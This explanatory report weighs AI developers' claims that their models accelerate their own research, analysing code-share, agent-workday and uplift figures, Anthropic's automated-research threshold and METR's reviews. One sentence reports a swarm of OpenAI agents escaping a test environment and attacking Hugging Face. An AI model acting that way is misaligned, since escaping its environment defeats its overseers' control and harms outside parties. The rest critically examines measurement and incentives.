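# Credibility of AI developers' public claims of AI-accelerated research

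## What AI developers say about AI doing their research

The companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), say that those models now do much of the work of making better ones. Some of their statements give the percentage of code that AI writes, and a few are claims that progress itself has sped up. The developers hold nearly all the evidence on whether these statements are true. If AI does speed up AI development, each gain could bring the next one sooner, and governments would have less time to respond than the past pace of progress suggests.

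### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one at or near the best of its time. To develop one, researchers start with an idea for a change, say to the model's structure, its data or the way it learns. They write code to try the idea, run small experiments and study the results. Changes that work go into a large training run, in which thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers over weeks or months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) also lists writing tests to judge the model and looking for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training. A failure at any step can delay everything else. Below, "AI research" means all of this work, including the engineering.

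An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out multi-step work, such as writing code, running it and acting on the result. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes how Claude, working as an agent, debugged a routine upgrade that had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting after another, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic would have expected it to take two to three days.

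Agents do much less of the high-level planning. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of AI research (deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating) and found that such planning made up a minimal fraction. If agents took over the planning too, the result would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human work.

### Four things a claim may assert

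The simplest claim is about the share of work AI does, such as the percentage of new code it writes. An activity measure is a count of work done, regardless of its value, such as lines of code merged into the company's codebase, experiments run, or hours agents spent running. Researcher uplift is how many times more useful work a researcher gets done with AI than without it. The progress multiplier is the rate at which a developer's models improve with AI help, divided by what the rate would be without it.

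These quantities can differ greatly. Suppose a developer needs 100 days to produce each improved model. Its staff spend 70 of those days waiting for experiments and training runs to finish, 20 choosing experiments and interpreting results, and 10 writing code. Then agents start writing 90% of the code. The coding stage shrinks only from 10 days to 4, because people still write the other 10% and check what the agents write. The agents also produce many tests and small tools that staff would not have written themselves, so the total amount of code triples.

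The developer can now truthfully announce that AI writes 90% of its code and that its code output has tripled. Its researchers now do 30 days' work in 24, an uplift of 1.25. The whole cycle takes 94 days instead of 100, so the progress multiplier is 100 ÷ 94, or about 1.06. Even if coding took no time, the multiplier would reach only 1.11. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic reports reaching this limit when agents wrote so much code that human review became a bottleneck.

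A 90% share does not prove that the multiplier is small, either. If coding had taken 60 of the 100 days, the same proportional saving would have cut the cycle to 64 days, for a multiplier of about 1.56. Agents might also shorten the waiting by catching a bug before it ruins a week-long run. To estimate the multiplier from the share, a reader would also need to know how long each part of the cycle took before agents were introduced.

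Uplift is a better guide, but it too is much larger than the speedup in overall progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR but was giving her own opinion, explained why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 2026). She treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used in training and the software advances that use it more efficiently. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, software has to advance more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. She suggests 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then allows a range of 2 to 3 for uncertainty.

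Software advances in turn need both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra gives the two equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard economic formula that raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. The pace of discovery then grows only with the square root of labour, so making discovery 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Under the same assumptions, a fourfold labour uplift makes software advances come twice as fast and overall progress roughly 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. Nobody has measured the weights, and other values would change the result considerably. But as long as researchers need chips as well as time, it is hard to see how progress could speed up by as much as labour increases.

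Every speedup also needs a baseline, the earlier period or the condition without AI that it is compared with. People are careless with baselines. Anthropic's essay opens by saying that its engineers ship eight times as much code as in 2021–2025, but later makes the comparison with 2024. Fortune (2026) gave the baseline as "before 2025". Code per engineer was level from 2021 to 2024 and rose during 2025, so including 2025 would raise the baseline and lower the multiple.

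The progress multiplier's baseline is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe how fast the same company would have moved in the same year without AI. A developer can compare its current rate of progress with its rate a year ago, but the difference may come partly from new chips, new staff or a good human idea. Attribution is the problem of deciding how much of the difference AI accounts for.

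### The public statements

The main statements from 2025 to early December 2026 are these, with the kind of claim each one makes.

- Autumn 2025: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, as Gear Live (2026) recounts, which is a target for what a system can do and asserts none of the four things.
- March 2026: Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, spoke of "a whole research lab in a data center" to Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, again a target, with 2028 as the date for the full system.
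- 4 June 2026: Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, claimed a share (over 80% of merged code), a rise in activity (the eightfold figure) and an uplift (a median of about 4, by researchers' own estimates).
- June 2026: Clark forecast a faster rate of progress "in coming years" in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, without giving a multiplier.
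- June 2026: OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in its systems, a line quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, and put no quantity on them.
- 6 September 2026: OpenAI announced that it had reached its research-intern goal and reported rising activity, in agent use, code and experiments.
- October 2026: Google claimed a share in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), where AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).
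- Early November 2026: Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, in a filing that Cotra quotes, and this amounts to a claim about the progress multiplier.
- 18 November 2026: OpenAI said that agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, as Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported, which is a success rate and comes nearest to a claim about share.
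- 29 November 2026: Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, a claim about the rate of progress with no number attached.

Most of the numbers in this list are shares and activity measures. Anthropic's filing comes closest to giving a progress multiplier. The threshold it refers to requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI rather than extra computing power as the plausible cause. The filing's wording, "may imminently meet", is hedged. OpenAI warned in September that the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with its activity figures, though it also thought agents were "meaningfully accelerating" research.

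Readers easily drop such warnings when they repeat a claim. OpenAI had written that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labour, where a workday is eight hours. Kahn's (2026) Fortune article, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported this as more than three days of "research output" for every human day. But an agent's eight-hour run counts as one agent-workday whether it finds something important or produces nothing useful.

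The term "recursive self-improvement" causes similar trouble. Anthropic uses it for a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and said in June that "we are not there yet". Kavukcuoglu was describing something already at work in November. The News International explains the term in that story as AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next models, and adds that about 88% of code changes at Google still need repeated human guidance or contributions. That may be a great deal of AI assistance, but it falls well short of models building models with little or no human work. The two companies may be at much the same stage but using the term differently.

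### Who measures from outside

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is one of two organisations that come up in almost every attempt to check such claims. It is a nonprofit that publishes research on the abilities and dangers of advanced AI, and it sometimes gets unusual access to AI companies. For a risk report in the first half of 2026, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and unpublished information about how the companies used them (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

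METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and establishes how long each one takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes 50% of the time. A 12-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model works for 12 hours or that it can be trusted with a 12-hour job. In its essay, Anthropic describes tasks that models "can reliably complete" and gives the 50% success rate only in a footnote, which adds that the trend looks similar at 80%. According to the essay, the horizon of Anthropic's models rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, and to 12 hours a year after that.

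Epoch AI is a research group that gathers data on AI models, chips and spending. Its *Epoch Capabilities Index* page describes the ECI, a single score that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, so that people can compare models released at different times. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, and the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes an "OpenAI ECI".

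An index of this kind can be used to measure the rate of progress. If a developer's best model gains 10 points in one year and 20 in the next, the rate has doubled, provided that a point represents the same improvement across the scale. Neither the index nor the time horizon shows what caused the progress, because both measure how good the finished models are. A company that bought twice as many chips might show the same curve as one whose agents had begun to do the research.

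Finding the cause requires access to the company's internal evidence, which outsiders have so far had only on the company's terms. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that METR examined Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and judged that development was going about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes that conclusion, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version. No outsider examined OpenAI's research intern, and Gear Live pointed out that the company chose and defined the goal, took the measurements and graded itself. None of this makes the developers' statements false, and the developers may well be the only people in a position to know whether they are true.

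## Reasons to overstate the speedup and reasons to understate it

If people believe that a developer's models speed up its research, the developer can raise more money, hire better people, sell more software and have more influence with governments. It also has reasons to understate the speedup. For example, Anthropic has a written policy under which fast enough progress leads to extra safety work and outside scrutiny.

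### What a developer gains from the claim

Investors pay for expected profits, and a company whose models help to build better models might keep extending its lead. This gives developers a reason to overstate the speedup. A funding round on 28 May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and on 1 June the company filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. *When AI builds itself* appeared on 4 June, and the public filing followed in the autumn. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that some observers wondered whether Anthropic wanted to stir up hype before the IPO.

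The timing is weaker evidence of a financial motive than it seems. The essay came too late to raise the price in the May round and almost five months before the public filing. Three of the main labs had IPOs ahead of them, as Nolan notes, and companies that raise money this often will publish almost everything close to a financing event. Anthropic had also said something similar on 10 February, when it wrote in the change log for its safety policy that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic stood to profit from the essay, but it might well have published the same essay without an IPO ahead.

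The case for a recruitment motive rests mostly on inference. Researchers presumably want to work where progress is fastest, and good hires are valuable. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the company's speedup. But Anthropic's essay would be an odd way to attract recruits, because the company predicts in it that people will stop writing code entirely and quotes an employee who feels on good days that "nothing I do matters".

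There is better evidence for a sales motive, because developers sell the same agents that their staff use. Anthropic writes that Claude's share of the company's code was in the low single digits before its coding agent, Claude Code, came out in February 2025. It marks the launch on its chart of code per engineer and measures Claude's success in Claude Code sessions. It also says that a 100-person company can increasingly do the work of a 1,000-person one. A software buyer could read all this as a customer case study. MiniMax is a plainer case. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*, the Chinese developer marketed its M2.7 model in March as "self-evolving", based on internal benchmarks that nobody had replicated.

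Customers care mostly about how much work an agent does for its user, so the sales motive should inflate figures for code and researcher uplift in particular. Investors have more reason to care about the progress multiplier.

The last reason to overstate the speedup is to gain influence over policy. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it uses safety rules to slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects this. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed legal obligations for developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Those rules would bind Anthropic and its largest rivals but spare small companies, which counts against the idea that Anthropic wants to suppress start-ups. A leading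 developer can still gain from helping to write the rules, as Tom's Hardware argues, and a government that thinks time is short is more likely to listen to the company that warned it.

### The marketing charge and the replies

Some critics doubt that Anthropic means what it says. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa of Bentley University says he does not think the call for a slowdown is genuine. Mark Riedl, a professor of computing at Georgia Tech, posted that the big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train". Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about whether it had overstated what its systems can do.

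The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the reasoning instead. According to Tom's Hardware, he called the essay a "bait and switch" because Anthropic had shown faster coding under human direction rather than a system that improves itself. Giansiracusa likewise thinks that more AI-written code is a sign of a helpful tool, not of "a great leap". Tom's Hardware adds that Anthropic published no breakdown of how much of its models' recent improvement came from AI's own work and how much from computing power, data and human-led research. These objections are stronger than the complaint about motive because they would stand even if Anthropic had nothing to sell.

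One reply is that Anthropic discloses weaknesses in the essay's evidence, which advertisers rarely do. It writes that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that the true uplift was probably lower than its staff estimated. It also reports a test of research judgment in which its best model proposed a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time, but says it had picked moments when the researcher was about to take a detour. When the researcher had chosen well, the models proposed a better step only about 20% of the time.

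But the 20% is in a footnote, while the introduction gives the eightfold figure without a caveat. Nolan and Scientific American both repeated it that way. Anthropic can fairly say that it told careful readers the truth, but it could also have predicted that the eightfold figure would be the one people repeated.

The other reply is that people at Anthropic sincerely believe what they say. The essay quotes staff from internal discussions, including one who had not written any code for about five months. Anthropic chose the quotes, so they are weak evidence of what most staff think. Even if nearly everyone there believes in the speedup, they could be wrong about its size. People who expect AI to transform research are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic.

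### Anthropic's early warning threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, has a threshold for automated research that Anthropic's models can reach in either of two ways. The first is that they could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

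- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity, so that the trend would probably lead to further acceleration.

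Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training in a baseline year uses 3 times as much computing power and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". A year at double that rate would bring an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not by itself count as doubling the rate of progress. An earlier version of the policy could have meant either kind of doubling, and Anthropic clarified it in April 2026.

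Anthropic's August 2026 risk report calls the doubling threshold "a potential early warning" rather than the disaster itself, in a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic most fears progress that feeds on itself until it produces a scaleup of between a thousandfold and ten billionfold in a single year.

By the time its models reach the threshold, Anthropic plans to have finished ambitious security projects, to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, and to test its models' behaviour and safeguards more thoroughly. Some of this comes from a roadmap whose goals it does not treat as hard commitments. Once its models cross the threshold, Anthropic must also get outside review of any risk report with significant redactions. The reviewer must see everything except what Anthropic must legally withhold, and then comment publicly, including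 on whether the redactions were reasonable.

Nothing in this list requires Anthropic to stop training. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that under the original policy, the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026, partly because, as one executive explained in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that the old threshold for automated research was getting hard to rule out. Whatever the reason for the change, it gave Anthropic much less to lose by honestly admitting that it had reached such a threshold.

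If Anthropic declares the threshold crossed while its security projects are unfinished, it admits that it is behind its own plan, so it still has a motive to place itself just below the threshold. It also has some room to do so, because the definition leaves a lot to its judgment, including which rate it "would expect" and what counts as plausible.

Anthropic's public August report put the speedup at less than a factor of 2, though the company was less sure of this in the private version that METR read. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In November, Cotra judged from METR's evidence about October that Anthropic had crossed it. This does not prove that Anthropic understated the speedup, because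 an honest company with a true value near 2 might have written much the same report. But it is evidence against the idea that the company always exaggerates. If staff were inventing the speedup for the public, they would hardly have been more open to a higher figure in private.

The incentive may also depend on the audience. Anthropic told readers of a safety report that it was below the threshold, and a few months later told prospective investors that it might imminently reach that threshold. The change could be due to progress in between, or to the difference in audience, since acceleration worries readers of risk reports and may please investors.

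### Regulation, alarm and rivals

Fear of regulation ought to keep developers quiet about acceleration, but it does not seem to have kept OpenAI or Anthropic quiet. On the day OpenAI published its September figures, it published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Kahn, Pachocki hoped for voluntary slowdowns and wanted the labs' safety frameworks to become mandatory, enforced by auditors and government agencies. Developers that fear regulation more may say less, but outsiders cannot distinguish a developer that keeps quiet for this reason from one with nothing to report.

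News of faster research can also frighten people, especially when it comes with other bad news. OpenAI published its figures weeks after a swarm of its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. In August, Anthropic reported signs of acceleration in the same document where it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their makers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also said in that document that it would keep a stronger model for internal use, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported.

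Alarm can also help a developer. A model that seems too dangerous to release also seems powerful, so some researchers are wary of such announcements. But not everyone outside the companies thinks the warnings are inflated. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic understated the risks.

The best-documented motive is to avoid helping rivals. METR disclosed that Anthropic described its redactions to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

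A developer's wish to keep its methods from competitors affects the evidence it publishes much more than its headline claim. It can announce that it is moving twice as fast without revealing how, but the training metrics behind the announcement might show a competitor what to copy. Developers are therefore likely to publish confident overall figures with little support whether or not the figures are true, so missing support is weaker evidence of bluffing than it would be in a field with fewer trade secrets.

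### How far a motive should lower belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much to discount a developer's claim because the developer profits from making it. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that AI has doubled a developer's rate of progress, and the developer then announces that it has. To revise that 30%, the reader needs to estimate how likely the developer would be to announce this if it were true, and how likely if it were false.

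Suppose the developer would announce a doubling 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not. Out of 1,000 such cases, the doubling is real in 300, and the developer announces it in 270 of those. The developer also announces a doubling in 420 of the 700 cases where there is none. So 270 of the 690 announcements are true, and the reader's belief should rise from 30% to only 39%. If the developer would announce a doubling in just 10% of the cases where there is none, only 70 announcements would be false, and the reader's belief should rise to 270 out of 340, or 79%.

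The percentages are invented, but they show the difference between discounting an announcement and treating it as evidence against the claim. A reader who had gone up to 79% and then learns how much the developer gains from the claim should come most of the way back to 30%. Even if the developer would announce a doubling 90% of the time whether or not it had one, the reader should stay at 30%. Belief should fall below 30% only if developers are more likely to announce a doubling when they don't have one, which might be true of a company that is falling behind its competitors and needs money.

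When a statement is almost as likely to be made whether or not it is true, people keep roughly the opinion they started with. This fits the reactions to Anthropic's essay that saanyaojha described in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, where believers took the essay as a warning from insiders and sceptics took it as "safety theater".

Agreement between developers is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of announcing a speedup if it is real and a 60% chance if it isn't. Three independent announcements would then raise belief in the speedup from 30% to 59%. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for the same investors and customers, so if one of them has a reason to exaggerate, the others probably do too, and the second and third announcements are weaker evidence than the first.

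The same arithmetic applies to a developer that is reluctant to admit a twofold speedup. Suppose it would concede one 40% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. A reader who starts out 30% confident in the speedup should then rise to 77% if the developer concedes it, but fall only to 21% if it doesn't. On these numbers, a reader should have learned little from Anthropic's August statement that its speedup was still below a factor of 2.

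### What the claims cost the companies that make them

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. A costly signal is an action that would harm the sender too much to be worth taking if the claim behind it were false. A statement against interest harms the person who makes it, so they have little reason to make it unless it is true.

Developers could exaggerate most of the published figures with little risk of being caught by outsiders, who cannot, for example, count the lines of code in Anthropic's codebase. Inventing a figure would still be risky, because many employees could contradict it. Anthropic promises in its policy to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns. Employees are less likely to object to a number that is accurate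 but misleading. Anthropic's support for a pause also commits it to little, at least for now, because it expects to slow down only if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably do the same, and the means of verifying this do not exist yet.

A developer's spending on agents is more informative. Kahn reports that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run them, and researchers at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI is unlikely to spend this much for publicity, so the spending is good evidence that the company finds agents useful. But agents could be well worth the money without doubling the rate of progress.

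Anthropic also took a risk by giving METR access, because METR could have reported that it found no speedup. From 12 August to 29 October, before declaring the threshold crossed, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers, according to Brinsa. Anthropic limited the risk by keeping the right to redact and to refuse individual requests, but METR controlled its own conclusions and could disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

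Developers' clearest statements against their own interest are the limits they admit to. OpenAI gained nothing obvious by warning that overall progress would probably not keep up with its activity figures, and Anthropic gained little by writing that its eightfold figure was too high. A small admission can make the larger claim somewhat more believable, but the caveats are still generally more credible than the headline claims.

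It is harder to tell whether Anthropic had more reason to overstate or understate what it told investors about the threshold. The company was admitting that its own early-warning threshold may soon be met, but that news may also appeal to investors who want to own the fastest-moving developer. A false statement to investors carries more legal risk than one in a blog post, although few later events could contradict the phrase "may imminently meet".

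## How internal activity data become a public figure

Anthropic and OpenAI build most of their published figures from records their tools already keep, such as which code engineers merged and how long agents ran. To turn these records into a percentage or a multiple, someone has to choose what to count, what to divide it by, and who judges whether the work succeeded. Both companies explain many of these choices, though often in a footnote or an appendix.

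### Lines of code at Anthropic

Anthropic's figure of over 80% is the share of lines of code merged into production that its tracking system could attribute to Claude. The true share may be higher, since Anthropic says in a footnote that the tracking has gaps and that other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but their figures include scripts and experimental code, which the 80% figure excludes.

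That omission matters for a claim about AI research, because researchers often write code for a single experiment and never merge it. The merged code also includes software for Anthropic's products, since the essay mentions bugs in it that caused incidents on claude.ai. The 80% figure is good evidence that Claude writes most of the company's production code, but it doesn't show who had the ideas or how long people spent directing and checking the work.

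Anthropic calculated the eightfold figure by dividing the lines of code merged per day by the number of people contributing code. The essay attributes the rise to "the typical engineer", but Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that the chart shows a mean across everyone who wrote merged code in the past twelve months. In an extreme case, the mean would still be 8 if one engineer in ten merged 71 times as much code as before and the other nine merged the same amount as before.

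Anthropic says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the count, but agents may still write long-winded code. Epoch AI has tried measuring estimated working time instead, using about 7,500 public pull requests (proposed code changes) for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models read each request's description, commit messages and a sample of the changed code, then estimated how long the work would take a person. Epoch used the median estimate. A thousand lines of boilerplate add little to this measure. It depends on AI models' estimates of human effort, and effort does not show how valuable the work is, but Anthropic could run the same analysis on its own code.

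### From eight times the code to faster progress

Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it 8 times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. A 10-hour job now takes 5 + 5/8 = 5.625 hours, so the researcher works 10/5.625 = 1.78 times as fast overall. If progress depends equally on labour and computing power, as in Cotra's model, the progress multiplier is the square root of 1.78, or about 1.33. If coding took only a fifth of the time, the researcher would work 1.21 times as fast and the progress multiplier would be 1.10.

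Anthropic's figure of 8 is a quantity of code, but this calculation treats it as a speed. The researcher in the example finishes 1.78 times as many jobs. If each job needs as much code as before, the total amount of code also rises only 1.78 times, and it could at most double even if coding took no time. Faster coding alone therefore cannot explain Anthropic's eightfold rise. Either a piece of research now involves far more code, or much of the extra code is padding or serves some other purpose.

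Kwa instead starts from the quantity of code and asks how much more research people get done if they produce 8 times as much. He presents the analysis as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. His simplest version is a Cobb-Douglas formula with two inputs, code and all other research work, each with a weight of one half. If the other work stays constant, research output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

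Cobb-Douglas builds in an assumption about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and writing. Kwa therefore tried a more general formula in which this can vary. It has a parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution, which is low if research needs code and other work in fixed proportions and high if one can easily replace the other. Let *s* be how many times faster agents make an hour of coding, *U* the researcher uplift and *M* the rise in total code. If coding used to take half of the time, and researchers always divide their time so as to get the most research done, then:

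*U* = (½*s*<sup>σ−1</sup> + ½)<sup>1/(σ−1)</sup> and *M* = *s*<sup>σ</sup>*U*<sup>1−σ</sup>

Setting *M* to 8 gives these results (σ = 1 is the Cobb-Douglas case):

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift is nearly the same in every row. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would want 8 times as much of it only if writing it had become extremely fast, which would also free their time for everything else. When code is a good substitute, they move most of their time into coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough to produce the same amount of code.

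The result depends heavily on the share of their time researchers spent coding before they had agents. Kwa uses one half, roughly the median of what people told him, and says he is quite unsure of it. In the Cobb-Douglas version, a share of one third would give an uplift of 2, and one fifth would give about 1.5.

Kwa concludes that uplift from coding agents at Anthropic is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. He converts uplift into overall progress with a weight of 0.55 on labour, slightly more than Cotra's half. An uplift of 2.83 becomes a progress multiplier of 1.77, and doubling the rate of progress would require an uplift of about 3.5. Depending on the model, the same eightfold figure implies that progress is a third faster or more than three quarters faster.

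The objections are mostly about whether a line of code is worth what it used to be:

- AI may use more lines for the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. At Kwa's rough central estimate of 1.83, only a 4.4-fold rise in code remains, and the Cobb-Douglas uplift falls to 2.1.
- Much of the new code may have little value. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggests that if AI is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of the code is nearly worthless, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. The uplift would then be about 1.6.
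- Researchers may not divide their time well. The model infers what code is worth from the fact that people chose to produce it, but they may choose it because working with agents is fun or because a company celebrates its code output.
- Agents may speed up unimportant code much more than important code. When Kwa allows for this, the estimate also becomes more sensitive to σ.

Kwa has a good answer to the first objection. Code per contributor was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that increase, so a wordier style can hardly explain the rest of the increase.

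The second objection is harder to answer, because people will write more low-value code as code becomes easier to produce. Anthropic says that Claude does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had not thought them worth four years of an engineer's time. But Kwa's model counts only agents' help with code, so the true uplift could also be higher than his estimate.

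### Anthropic's tests of Claude's work

To test Claude's research judgment, Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were using Claude Code on an open-ended problem, and picked 129 moments when the researcher set off on a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step. Anthropic's best model of April 2026 won 64% of the comparisons, and its best model of November 2025 won 51%.

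With 129 cases, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. A bigger problem is that the judge knew the researcher's step had led nowhere, but nobody tried the model's step, which might also have led nowhere. Anthropic warns that the comparison with people is not like-for-like and uses the results mainly to compare models. The results are reasonable evidence that the newer model has better judgment than the older one.

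Estimating how often Claude would improve on a researcher in ordinary work requires knowing how often researchers take a wrong turn, a figure the essay does not give. Anthropic's other rate, about 20% when the researcher had already chosen well, comes from a separate set of 127 moments. Together, the two rates imply that Claude would have the better suggestion about 24% of the time overall if researchers go wrong at one decision in ten, and 42% if they go wrong at half.

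A Claude judge also produced the success rate for everyday work. It counted a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But staff choose which tasks to give Claude, and Anthropic notes that changes in workload can shift the rate. A judge from the same model family as the agent may also miss the mistakes the agent missed.

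Two other results have scores that a computer can check. In one test, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and must make it run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In a footnote, Anthropic warns against treating the 52-times figure as a speedup of real training, because the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

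The other result comes from a research project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. A group of agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and designed the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Agents are evidently very good at experiments with a clear score, but Anthropic does not state how much of AI research consists of such experiments.

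In September, Anthropic shifted its measurement from lines of code to tasks. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers track the share of their AI research that AI performs. To measure this, Anthropic assembled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff carried out each task, and a separate Claude rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

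By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. The index weights tasks by the human working time they represent, so large amounts of trivial code can't inflate it as easily. It is a much better measure of Claude's share of the work than the 80% figure, although Claude still does the grading.

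### OpenAI's hours, dollars and experiments

OpenAI's best-known figure, 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, compares how long its research organisation's agents run with how long the staff work. Until June 2026, the staff worked more hours than the agents ran. By October the average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

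Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, warns against reading the 3.1 figure as a measure of productivity. If four agents try the same fix and three fail, the total running time is four times what one successful agent would have added. A faster model that finishes the same work in half the time lowers the total. OpenAI also sells agent use to customers, and it repeats the figure in an essay on how customers can get more work done and spend more as they find more value.

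Spending figures have similar problems. The median researcher's daily use of agents rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, and Udinmwen reports up to $23,000 for the heaviest users. These amounts are based on the API prices that outside customers pay, and OpenAI presumably spends less to run the models itself. A more expensive model would raise the dollar figure even if staff gave it the same work. Willison (2026) describes a chart from the September report in which median spending stayed fairly flat and then jumped to about $600 in August, perhaps because staff had gained access to a new model.

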